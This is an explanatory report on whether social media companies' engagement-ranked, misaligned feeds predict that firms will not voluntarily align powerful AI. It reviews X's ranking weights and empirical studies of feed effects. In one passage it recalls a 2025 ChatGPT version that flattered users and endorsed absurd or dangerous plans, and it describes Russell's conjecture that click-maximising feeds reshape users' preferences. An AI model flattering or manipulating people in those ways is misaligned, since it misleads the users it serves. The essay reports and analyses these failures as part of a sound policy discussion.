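# Whether companies that left their social media feeds misaligned will voluntarily align powerful AI

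## What is the argument from social media feeds to powerful AI?

Social media companies use software, called a feed ranking algorithm or recommender system, to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. On most large platforms, it favours the posts that the user is most likely to click, like, answer, share or spend time on. The industry calls this behaviour engagement. Critics have long argued that such feeds give people something other than what they value. Some now call these feeds misaligned, a term from AI research meaning that they pursue a goal that their users, or society, would not choose for them.

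On 31 October 2025, *Foom*, an online magazine about AI, argued that companies do not align their social media feeds, even though a feed is easier to control than a general-purpose AI system, and that it is therefore doubtful they will voluntarily align far more powerful AI. The magazine was responding to a study of the values expressed in the posts that X, formerly Twitter, shows its users. X then belonged to xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, so in this one case the same company owned the feed and was building powerful AI.

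The argument is short and leaves a good deal unstated. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Feeds are misaligned with their users, or with society.
2. The companies could have fixed them at a cost they could bear.
3. The companies knew of the fault and mostly chose to leave it.
4. The same motives govern the companies that develop powerful AI.
5. Nothing else, such as reputation, competition or law, will change the outcome.

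Conclusion: companies cannot be expected to align powerful AI voluntarily.

The argument depends on premises 2 and 3 more than it may seem to, because both are needed to draw conclusions about the companies' conduct from their feeds. If the companies had no workable alternative, a bad feed is evidence of a hard technical problem, not of anyone's unwillingness to solve it. If they had an alternative but did not know that their feeds did harm, ignorance explains the record as well as indifference does.

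The claim that feeds are easier to control than powerful AI is meant to make the argument stronger than an analogy. If a company neglects an easy fix, it will, other things being equal, also neglect a harder one. But other things may not be equal, since a failure of powerful AI might hurt the company itself far more than a bad feed ever has. Even if every premise is true, the argument is still a forecast based on one industry's record.

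### How a feed ranks posts

Some of what a feed rewards is public knowledge because Twitter published its method. On 31 March 2023, the company released the code of its recommendation algorithm and, separately, the engagement formula that turned predictions into a ranking. No major platform had published its engagement formula before. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the algorithm had a standard design of the kind most major platforms use.

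A machine-learning model, trained on how users behaved in the past, first estimates the chance that this particular user will take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it or replying to it. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has set for that action, and then adds up the results. Posts with higher totals go higher in the feed. In symbols:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

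Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is its weight. The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights. Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because it adjusted them often.

Twitter's model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the published weights. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose, then, that a user has a 10% chance of liking Post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For Post B the chances are 4% and 5%. Leaving all other actions aside, the scores are:

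- Post A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.695

So the post that the user is less likely to like ranks well above the other. Post B is an extreme case, since people usually like posts far more often than they answer them, but the result does not need an extreme case. With the chance of a like still at 4%, Post B overtakes Post A once its chance of a reply passes about 1.2%. (An early reading of Twitter's file, which NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* relayed, put a reply at 27 on the same scale. Twitter changed the file soon after the release, and 13.5 seems to be the revised figure. With 27, Post B wins by more.)

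*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that X released in August 2026, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a single viewer will take an action, not a count of the actions other people have taken. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the total much. The weights therefore don't show that Twitter valued one reply as much as 27 likes, and a heavy weight on replies doesn't by itself prove that a company prizes argument over approval.

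The formula does support a more modest conclusion, that none of its terms measures whether the user, looking back, is glad to have seen the post. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system is trained to increase in place of what its designers or users want. In 2023, the closest thing to a correction was the predicted chance that a user would mark a post as "not interested". Narayanan noted with approval that this term had a high weight. More than one company uses this method. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes how Facebook uses thousands of signals about a post and a user to predict what that user will find most interesting.

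X has since rebuilt its system and published more of it. In January 2026 X described a new ranking model, based on Grok, that predicts engagement from a user's history. The final score was still a weighted combination of the predictions, but X left out the weights. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* called this omission the central problem with the release. X published the weights in August, along with the filters that keep some posts out of the feed. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that people outside the company could run parts of the system themselves, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can confirm that the site runs the published code, and they seem to be right.

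The August model made about sixty predictions for each post. A like still counted 0.5, a reply had fallen to 5, and copying a post's link counted 20. Social Media Today gives much the same figures, based on Business Insider's reading of the code. With these weights, Post A scores 0.10 and Post B scores 0.27, so Post B still ranks higher, but the gap is smaller. The weight on a reply rose to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, presenting a boost of this kind as a remedy for ragebait, meaning posts that provoke angry replies.

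In 2023, Twitter's formula appeared to ignore passive behaviour, such as pausing on a post while scrolling. Narayanan thought this was good, because people cannot help staring at trash that they would never share. The August 2026 weights, however, include 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing time. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, described work on better predictions of viewing time and of which posts people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) points out that X has not explained how much these will count. Finishing a long post may be a better sign that a reader values it than an angry reply, but it may also be the kind of involuntary attention that Narayanan described.

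X had changed the weights again by December. Mick's commentary on the latest release, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists a like at 0.708 and a predicted "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. X had also built labels for posts that fish for replies, which would stop those posts from earning credit for the replies they attract, but Mick could not confirm that this last step was live. X has altered the settings several times in a few months, but it still uses the basic method of 2023, which predicts actions and adds up their weighted chances.

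### Aligned with whom?

Paul Christiano, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, defined an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. The definition leaves open who the operator is, and much of the disagreement about feeds comes from people assuming different operators.

Developer alignment means that a system does what the company that built it intends. User alignment means that a system serves what its users would endorse on reflection. Social alignment means that it serves the interests of everyone it affects, including people who do not use it.

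A feed that keeps people scrolling past advertisements may have excellent developer alignment and poor user alignment. The *Foom* article, when opened to discussion, asked whether tools like X's are misaligned at all or simply aligned with their owner's motives, as one should expect. These answers seem to conflict only if "aligned" is used without specifying with whom, since a tool can be aligned with its owner but not with its users.

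A feed can also be aligned with its users without being aligned with society. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019), an early essay on the subject, focuses mainly on the user. It proposes that feeds optimise for what people would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate, rather than for what they want in the moment, as today's feeds do. But a person might reflect at length and still endorse a feed full of contempt for their neighbours. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* points out that surveys and well-being scores, like clicks, capture individual values, and that a company that wants its feed to reflect other values has to model those directly. Replacing clicks with surveys could thus improve user alignment without improving social alignment.

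Companies have a commercial reason to pursue developer alignment, since a product that ignores its maker's intentions is hard to control and hard to sell. Social media feeds give little reason to doubt that they will try. Feeds do give reason to doubt that companies will align powerful AI with users and the public. Some researchers have a different worry, that a very capable system might escape its developer's control, and the history of feeds is at best indirect evidence about that.

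Alignment work is voluntary if no law, court order or settlement requires it. This includes work done for profit or to prevent a new law. The argument applies only when a company must give up revenue, speed or capability to make a system better aligned. If the company would lose nothing or gain overall, it can align the system out of self-interest.

Premise 5 is about what companies will do voluntarily. A law that compelled them to align their systems could prevent the outcome that *Foom* warns of, but it would not show that the premise is false. Someone who replies that regulators will step in may well agree that companies will not align their systems voluntarily.

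### Earlier versions of the comparison

The comparison between feeds and misaligned AI predates the *Foom* article, and most people who made it earlier claimed less. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used feeds that maximise clicks as an example of what happens when a machine pursues a fixed objective that leaves out much of what people care about. He argued that such feeds can change their users' preferences as well as serve them. Russell was criticising a way of designing AI, so one can accept his whole argument and still expect companies to switch to a better design when they have one.

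Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an even narrower claim in a tweet: "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". He did not say why companies left their feeds that way or whether a company such as OpenAI would do better, so his tweet supplies only premise 1 of the numbered argument.

Some commentators came closer to a prediction in the spring of 2025, after users noticed that a version of ChatGPT had begun to flatter them and approve of absurd or dangerous plans. They attributed the flattery to ordinary product development, in which a company tests changes on its users and ships whatever raises approval numbers, much as social media companies had done. OpenAI was able to correct the fault, and did. The commentators saw the underlying problem as the difference between what people say they want and what they click on, because a company that earns money from clicks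 has a reason to follow them. They therefore treated the failure to build feeds that people are happy with as a reason for pessimism about AI, but did not go as far as claiming that companies will act only if forced.

Vendrov and Nixon used the same comparison and reached nearly the opposite forecast. They considered three reasons why feeds were not already aligned: aligned feeds are not worth much money, aligning them is very difficult, or the solution is a public good in which no single company will invest enough. They favoured a mixture of the second and third. They thought companies would hold back from the early research, then invest heavily once someone had shown aligned feeds to be practical and profitable, as Google had done with image recognition after outsiders made the breakthrough. On that model, aligned feeds were inevitable, and a field of 10 to 30 researchers working for three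 to five years might bring them about three years sooner.

Vendrov and Nixon estimated a chance of about 30% that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis. They also listed as open questions when aligned feeds would emerge if nobody intervened and, if the answer was "never", why. The *Foom* article answers the second question by saying that the companies lack the will. Vendrov and Nixon's own model suggests that the necessary research is missing instead, which would make premise 2 false at least until that research was done.

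## Are social media feeds misaligned with their users and with society?

Researchers can test user alignment fairly directly by asking people what they value and comparing their answers with what the feed shows them. Social alignment is harder to test because it depends on effects that may spread from person to person over years. Most of the studies below concern X, and nearly all participants were American.

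### Do feeds show people what they value?

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed built to rank posts by the user's own values. It used 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and software multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results. X's own formula uses the same arithmetic, with predicted clicks in place of values. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human judgement by 0.95 points, while a single human labeller's scores typically differed from it by 1.07.

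Two experiments tested whether people could recognise such a value-ranked feed. In one, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the other, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several recognised it 62% of the time.

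Of these 250 people, 47 could adjust all 19 sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked four feeds for each of them, 188 in all, and compared the results with X's order. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders score 1, reversed orders score −1, and unrelated orders score about 0. Twenty posts make 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.06 means that the orderings agree on about 101 pairs, compared with the 95 expected by chance. The 0.06 is an average, and individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

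A tau near zero is a sign of indifference rather than hostility. X's order said almost nothing about which posts expressed the values that a user had chosen, but it did not push those posts to the bottom either. The figure also covers only posts that X had already picked for the user. If X picked suitable posts and then arranged them without regard to values, tau would still be near zero. (One detail of the method works in X's favour: tied posts kept X's order, which raises tau if it does anything.)

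People also want things from a feed that have little to do with their values, such as jokes, football scores and news of their friends. A feed that met all those wants perfectly might still have an order unrelated to one based on values alone. The experiments tested whether people could recognise a value-ranked feed, not whether they would rather use it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see in their feeds. That seems right about X's ordering, but it doesn't follow that users would be happier with a value-ranked feed.

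A second study, with several of the same researchers, found something worse than indifference to users' values. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected two feeds from each of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024: "Following", which holds posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You", which the algorithm selects. They identified which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted into "For You", and compared these with the values each user professed.

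They used rank correlations, which also run from −1 to 1. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, so people seem to choose whom to follow reasonably well. The correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. These correlations are weak, and the claim that X's algorithm works against its users' values is well supported only for Democrats.

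The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring for others. The people who set sliders in the earlier study gave their largest boost to posts about others' welfare. That study also found that pleasure and novelty were the most common values in X's feeds. This is compatible with a bias towards tradition, since a value can be common in a feed simply because people post about it a lot.

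Epstein and colleagues point to replies to explain why an algorithm trained on people's behaviour would end up at odds with their values. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. Replies were only 6.8% of all engagement, but X's formula gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. A user who keeps arguing with posts she objects to may therefore cause the algorithm to show her more of them.

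This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers want an experiment to test it. X has also reduced the weight on replies since 2024, so repeating the study might give a different result. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary for the public, goes further than the paper by saying that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The paper did not find this for likes or reposts.

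### What users say about the posts themselves

Asking people about particular posts is simpler than judging feeds by abstract values. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate the ten posts at the top of their algorithmic feed and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Participants rated the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

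Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than a plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread. A difference of 0.06 would lift a typical post from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.) Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time evidently gave them very little extra satisfaction.

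But people wanted the political posts the algorithm chose less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's posts as a whole were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each. After reading them, people said they felt worse about their political opponents.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) gives some reason to take seriously what people say they want. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, since a person may tell a researcher that she wants serious reporting because it sounds better than gossip. People were more likely to take up recommendations based on their actual choices, and enjoyed them more. But when recommendations followed what they ideally wanted, they felt that their time had been better spent, and they were more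 willing to pay for the service and to use it again. User alignment concerns what people would endorse on reflection, so it gives more weight to whether they feel their time was well spent than to how much they enjoyed it.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty posts according to that person's own ratings. The re-ranked feed contained less anger and hostility. But hostility fell mainly because attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform choosing from millions of posts, rather than twenty, might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome. Epstein also concedes that ranking by users' values could produce feeds that merely echo their tastes.

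### Effects on politics

Much of the worry about social alignment concerns affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The best-known experiments found that feeds had no measurable effect on it. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The chronological feed showed people less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

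One related experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook's feed, and another reduced posts from like-minded sources. Neither had a significant effect on affective polarization, though people whose feeds held no reshared posts knew slightly less about the news. The second experiment was published as "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing" (listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the project's latest paper, reports a similar result for misinformation. Cutting people's exposure to pages and accounts that repeatedly published false claims by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among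 the people who had seen the most of these sources.

An experiment on X did find an effect, perhaps because it changed the content of the feed more directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they read them. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The extension pushed these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media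 feeds alters affective polarization*.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds stayed the same. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. American opinion has taken about three years to move that much. But the 95% confidence interval for the warming is wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

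The experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, but not that X's algorithm favours them. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues did find that Twitter's ranking raised the share of hostile posts. Together, the two studies make it likely that engagement ranking does some harm to relations between the parties, but neither traced the effects of ranking through to lasting attitudes.

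Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several issues. They gave more priority to subjects such as inflation, immigration and crime, and they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On a combined index of political attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on affective polarization.

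Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. People who later return to the chronological feed still follow the accounts they found through the algorithm. If so, the Meta experiments may have found no effect because they only turned the algorithm off, for people who had already used it for years. The researchers also note that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that no survey captured.

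This finding bears on social alignment because a ranking rule that was not designed to inform people about a war or a criminal investigation changed their opinions about both. The move to the right is not a harm in itself, and many people would welcome it. It may also have been unintended, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

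### What short experiments can miss

Every experiment described so far changed the feeds of some individuals and left the rest of the network alone. Suppose a feed rewards angry posts. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users notice which of their posts do well and write more like them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how people seek attention and status by repeating whatever behaviour the algorithm rewards. If researchers move one user to a chronological feed, she still reads posts written with the algorithm in mind and still talks to friends who use it. The researchers compare her with someone who kept the algorithm, but the change in what people write has affected them both, so the comparison does not measure it.

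During the Meta experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm because of the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the feed they used as the control. The chronological feed might have looked better compared with Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

The effects that such experiments miss could be large. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. If years of exposure across a whole society had 20 times the largest effect consistent with the Meta experiments, feeds would account for about 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the rise. The experiments neither rule this out nor support it. To find out, someone would have to change the ranking for whole towns or countries and compare them over several years, which only the platforms could do.

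### Do feeds change people to make them predictable?

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to change users' preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. It can then show them items they are sure to click. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he says, so the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

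Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing feeds did. He argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from making them more predictable would probably be lost in noise or be trivial compared with the gain from showing them what they already liked. He also distinguished between changing what people want and telling them about something new. If a feed introduces someone to a channel and she then watches all its videos, her clicks have become easier to predict, but her tastes may not have changed.

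The way feeds rank posts gives some support to these doubts. X's formula scores each post by what the user will probably do with it now. It does not reward the software for showing a post today that will make the user easier to please next month. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of a series of actions, could have that incentive. Facebook has experimented with this method for choosing when to send notifications, but it is unclear whether that system planned ahead at all. Feeds can also change people without the software planning to. Companies test new versions of their algorithms and keep those that bring users back, and a version might succeed because it changes users' habits, even if nobody at the company knows why it succeeded.

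Good evidence now supports Russell's claim that feeds influence people, but his claim that they do so in order to predict people better remains a conjecture. Gauthier and colleagues showed that a feed can alter people's opinions and, more durably, the accounts they follow. But following a new account is much like discovering a new channel in Freitas-Groff's example. The experiment did not measure whether users became more predictable, and it found no change in partisanship or affective polarization, where a push towards the extremes ought to show.

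### The sceptic's case

Some sceptics doubt that ranking algorithms have caused any major harm. American polarization had been growing for decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries adopted the same platforms without the same rise in polarization. In 2022, more American adults regularly got news from television (65%) than from social media (50%), so feeds are at most one influence among several.

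Sceptics can also point out that evidence against social media is not always evidence against ranking. In 2018, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month, and a broad index of political polarization fell. But much of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them to understand one party's point of view, and anyone who leaves Facebook will see less of that news. The two measures of affective polarization did not change significantly. People who leave Facebook also give up the algorithm, their friends' posts and the habit of scrolling all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

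Changing feeds could also make things worse. A feed that showed people only what they approve of on reflection might remove a lot of harmless fun. The chronological feed, which critics have often recommended, showed Facebook and Instagram users more untrustworthy content. Vendrov and Nixon's essay on aligning recommender systems drew similar objections, and one of the two later agreed that the evidence for specific harms was weak, but did not think their case depended on it.

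The sceptics are persuasive about polarization, since no experiment shows that engagement ranking caused much of its rise, and the timing suggests other causes. They are less persuasive if they mean that feeds are well aligned, because a feed can serve its users poorly without damaging democracy. Users did not want the political posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. They were rating the posts in front of them, so this finding doesn't depend on effects that build up over years.

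The evidence therefore supports a modest version of premise 1. The way X's algorithm ranks posts has little to do with what its users say they value. It has worked against the stated values of Democrats in particular, and it has shown people political posts they would rather not see. It can also shift political opinions, and the kinds of posts it has tended to promote make people colder towards their political opponents, at least for a week. The evidence about other platforms is thinner, and the evidence that feeds have gravely damaged society is inconclusive. The argument about powerful AI can proceed from this modest version, but it is somewhat weaker, because failing to fix a small or uncertain fault is weaker evidence about a company's character than ignoring a proven catastrophe.

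## Could companies have aligned their feeds without losing money?

Premise 2 is that companies could have aligned their feeds at a cost they could afford. If the cost was small, leaving the feeds as they were suggests indifference. A high cost would make inaction weaker evidence of indifference, but inaction would still show how companies choose when alignment conflicts with revenue, a choice that developers of powerful AI may also face.

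### A prediction from 2019

When Vendrov and Nixon published their essay on aligning recommender systems, one reader objected that some improvements needed no new research. The reader said Facebook already knew enough to train software to recognise inflammatory political news, and could have let users hide such news. The reader suggested that Facebook might not have done so because advertising rewards a company for keeping people on its site as long as possible. Another reader called the problem political, arguing that the algorithms were already doing what their creators intended.

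Ivan Vendrov replied that the lack of research was a bigger obstacle than incentives. He thought that 99% of Facebook's users never touch such switches, so a new one would not change any metric the company tracked, and no engineer or manager would gain by adding it. He added that users had little reason to trust a switch with so short a label, because it might hide an important story or a favourite comedian. But he believed that most companies, if given "a robust and well-validated metric" of value to users, would start optimising for it, even if they lost some growth or revenue in the short term. He cited Facebook's decision to demote news and Twitter's call for research into the "health" of its conversations as signs of goodwill.

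An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay. The engineer did not know how anyone would measure a recommender's alignment with its users, and so could not tell whether Netflix was making progress.

Vendrov's account of the missing switch is less convincing, because it is partly about incentives after all. Engineers ignore what the company does not track, and the company decides what to track. Vendrov was right that few people change their settings, but a company could get more people to use a setting by turning it on by default. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the option on themselves, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left it on when Meta turned it on for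 them.

Language models have made it possible to test his prediction about what companies would do with a good measure. By 2024, a model could estimate how much compassion or contempt a post expressed, or whether it would interest supporters of both parties. Outsiders could then rank real feeds by these scores and find out how much engagement the new ranking lost.

### Six months of altered feeds

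*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Its 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts each site was about to show and sent the text to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's feeds also went through the server but were not changed. The server held every feed for half a second so that differences in delay could not affect the comparison. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election.

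The researchers chose two of the five ranking algorithms themselves and found the other three through a competition:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, but also moved insults, moral outrage and similar material down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict the usual picture of Democrats or Republicans, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
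- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, which is roughly how much it grows in two and a half years in the United States, on average. Taken alone, the change in this gap was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People also trusted others in general slightly more. Their well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change measurably.

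Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and by 0.2 on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The changes in minutes are small because participants spent little time on the sites in their desktop browsers, about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

The results for each algorithm are below. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

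| Algorithm | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

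The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". The best evidence for this is total time on the three sites, which fell by 0.19 minutes out of about 8.5, or 2%. That drop is not significant at the 5% level, but the margin of error runs from a loss of nearly 5% to almost no change, so a real loss is more likely than not. The total number of likes, shares and other actions did not change measurably, and the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarization had no detectable effect on total time.

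However, no company owns all three sites, and Meta gains nothing when its users spend longer on X. Both of the algorithms that clearly reduced polarization also reduced users' desktop time on Facebook by about 7%, so the subtitle is wrong about Facebook. It may be too weak a claim about X, where most of the changes appear to have increased the time people spent.

The gain on X should be treated with caution. The headline times for all five algorithms are almost identical to a separate estimate for the two bridging algorithms alone. This is odd because Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X. A simple average of the five results in the table gives smaller changes: a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of 0.13 on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, says the team do not know why the platforms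 differed.

Stray and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion in the body of the paper, which the evidence supports better. They write that one cannot assume every platform is already at the point where any gain for society must hurt the business. If X could have made its feed less divisive while increasing use, its ranking in 2024 was poor even by commercial standards.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful on a site or seen something there that was bad for the world. Most of this effect came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts that the user had not chosen to follow. The researchers suggest that news about the other side may be a little depressing. In this report's terms, Add News improved social alignment and slightly worsened user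 alignment. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization about as much as Add News did without measurably worsening users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

The experiment has limits as an estimate of what aligning a feed would cost a company. It altered feeds only in desktop browsers, though people mostly use social media on their phones, and it did not record whether participants made up lost time on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that their algorithms drove people away. The researchers worked outside the platforms, so they could only reorder posts that each site had already selected or add posts from a limited stock. A platform that adopted one of the algorithms would also change what politicians and journalists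 have reason to write. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, but their design cannot show whether it would raise or lower the commercial cost.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid for part of the work, and some of its staff were among the researchers. Both bridging algorithms used Jigsaw's software for scoring comments, so Google had an interest in their success. But Add News, which did not use that software, reduced polarization just as much.

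The project gave stronger evidence that this kind of ranking was technically feasible. A university team with outside funding built five working algorithms for three platforms, and the algorithms met the half-second limit more than 95% of the time. Companies with direct access to their own systems would have found this easier. By late 2024, at least, a platform could not plausibly have claimed that its engineers were unable to rank posts by such qualities.

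### What happens when toxic posts disappear

An earlier experiment measured something closer to revenue. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in 2022 and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from a random group of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Software scored each text by the estimated share of readers who would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. This removed about 7% of what people would have seen and cut the average toxicity of the rest of their feed by 73% compared with the control group.

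Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%. People saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimated, using advertising prices at the time, that the two companies lost about $440 on this small sample over the six weeks. Some of the lost time went to sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. Jiménez-Durán points out in ProMarket that a company will invest too little in reducing toxicity if other platforms get some of the benefit in this way.

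Two experiments with different methods cut desktop time on Facebook by similar amounts, about 7% and 9%, although two of the researchers worked on both. A company might recover the lost revenue if advertisers paid more to appear beside more pleasant posts, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers would pay enough. After Musk bought Twitter and many advertisers complained about the posts around their adverts, the price of a thousand advert views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 by 2024.

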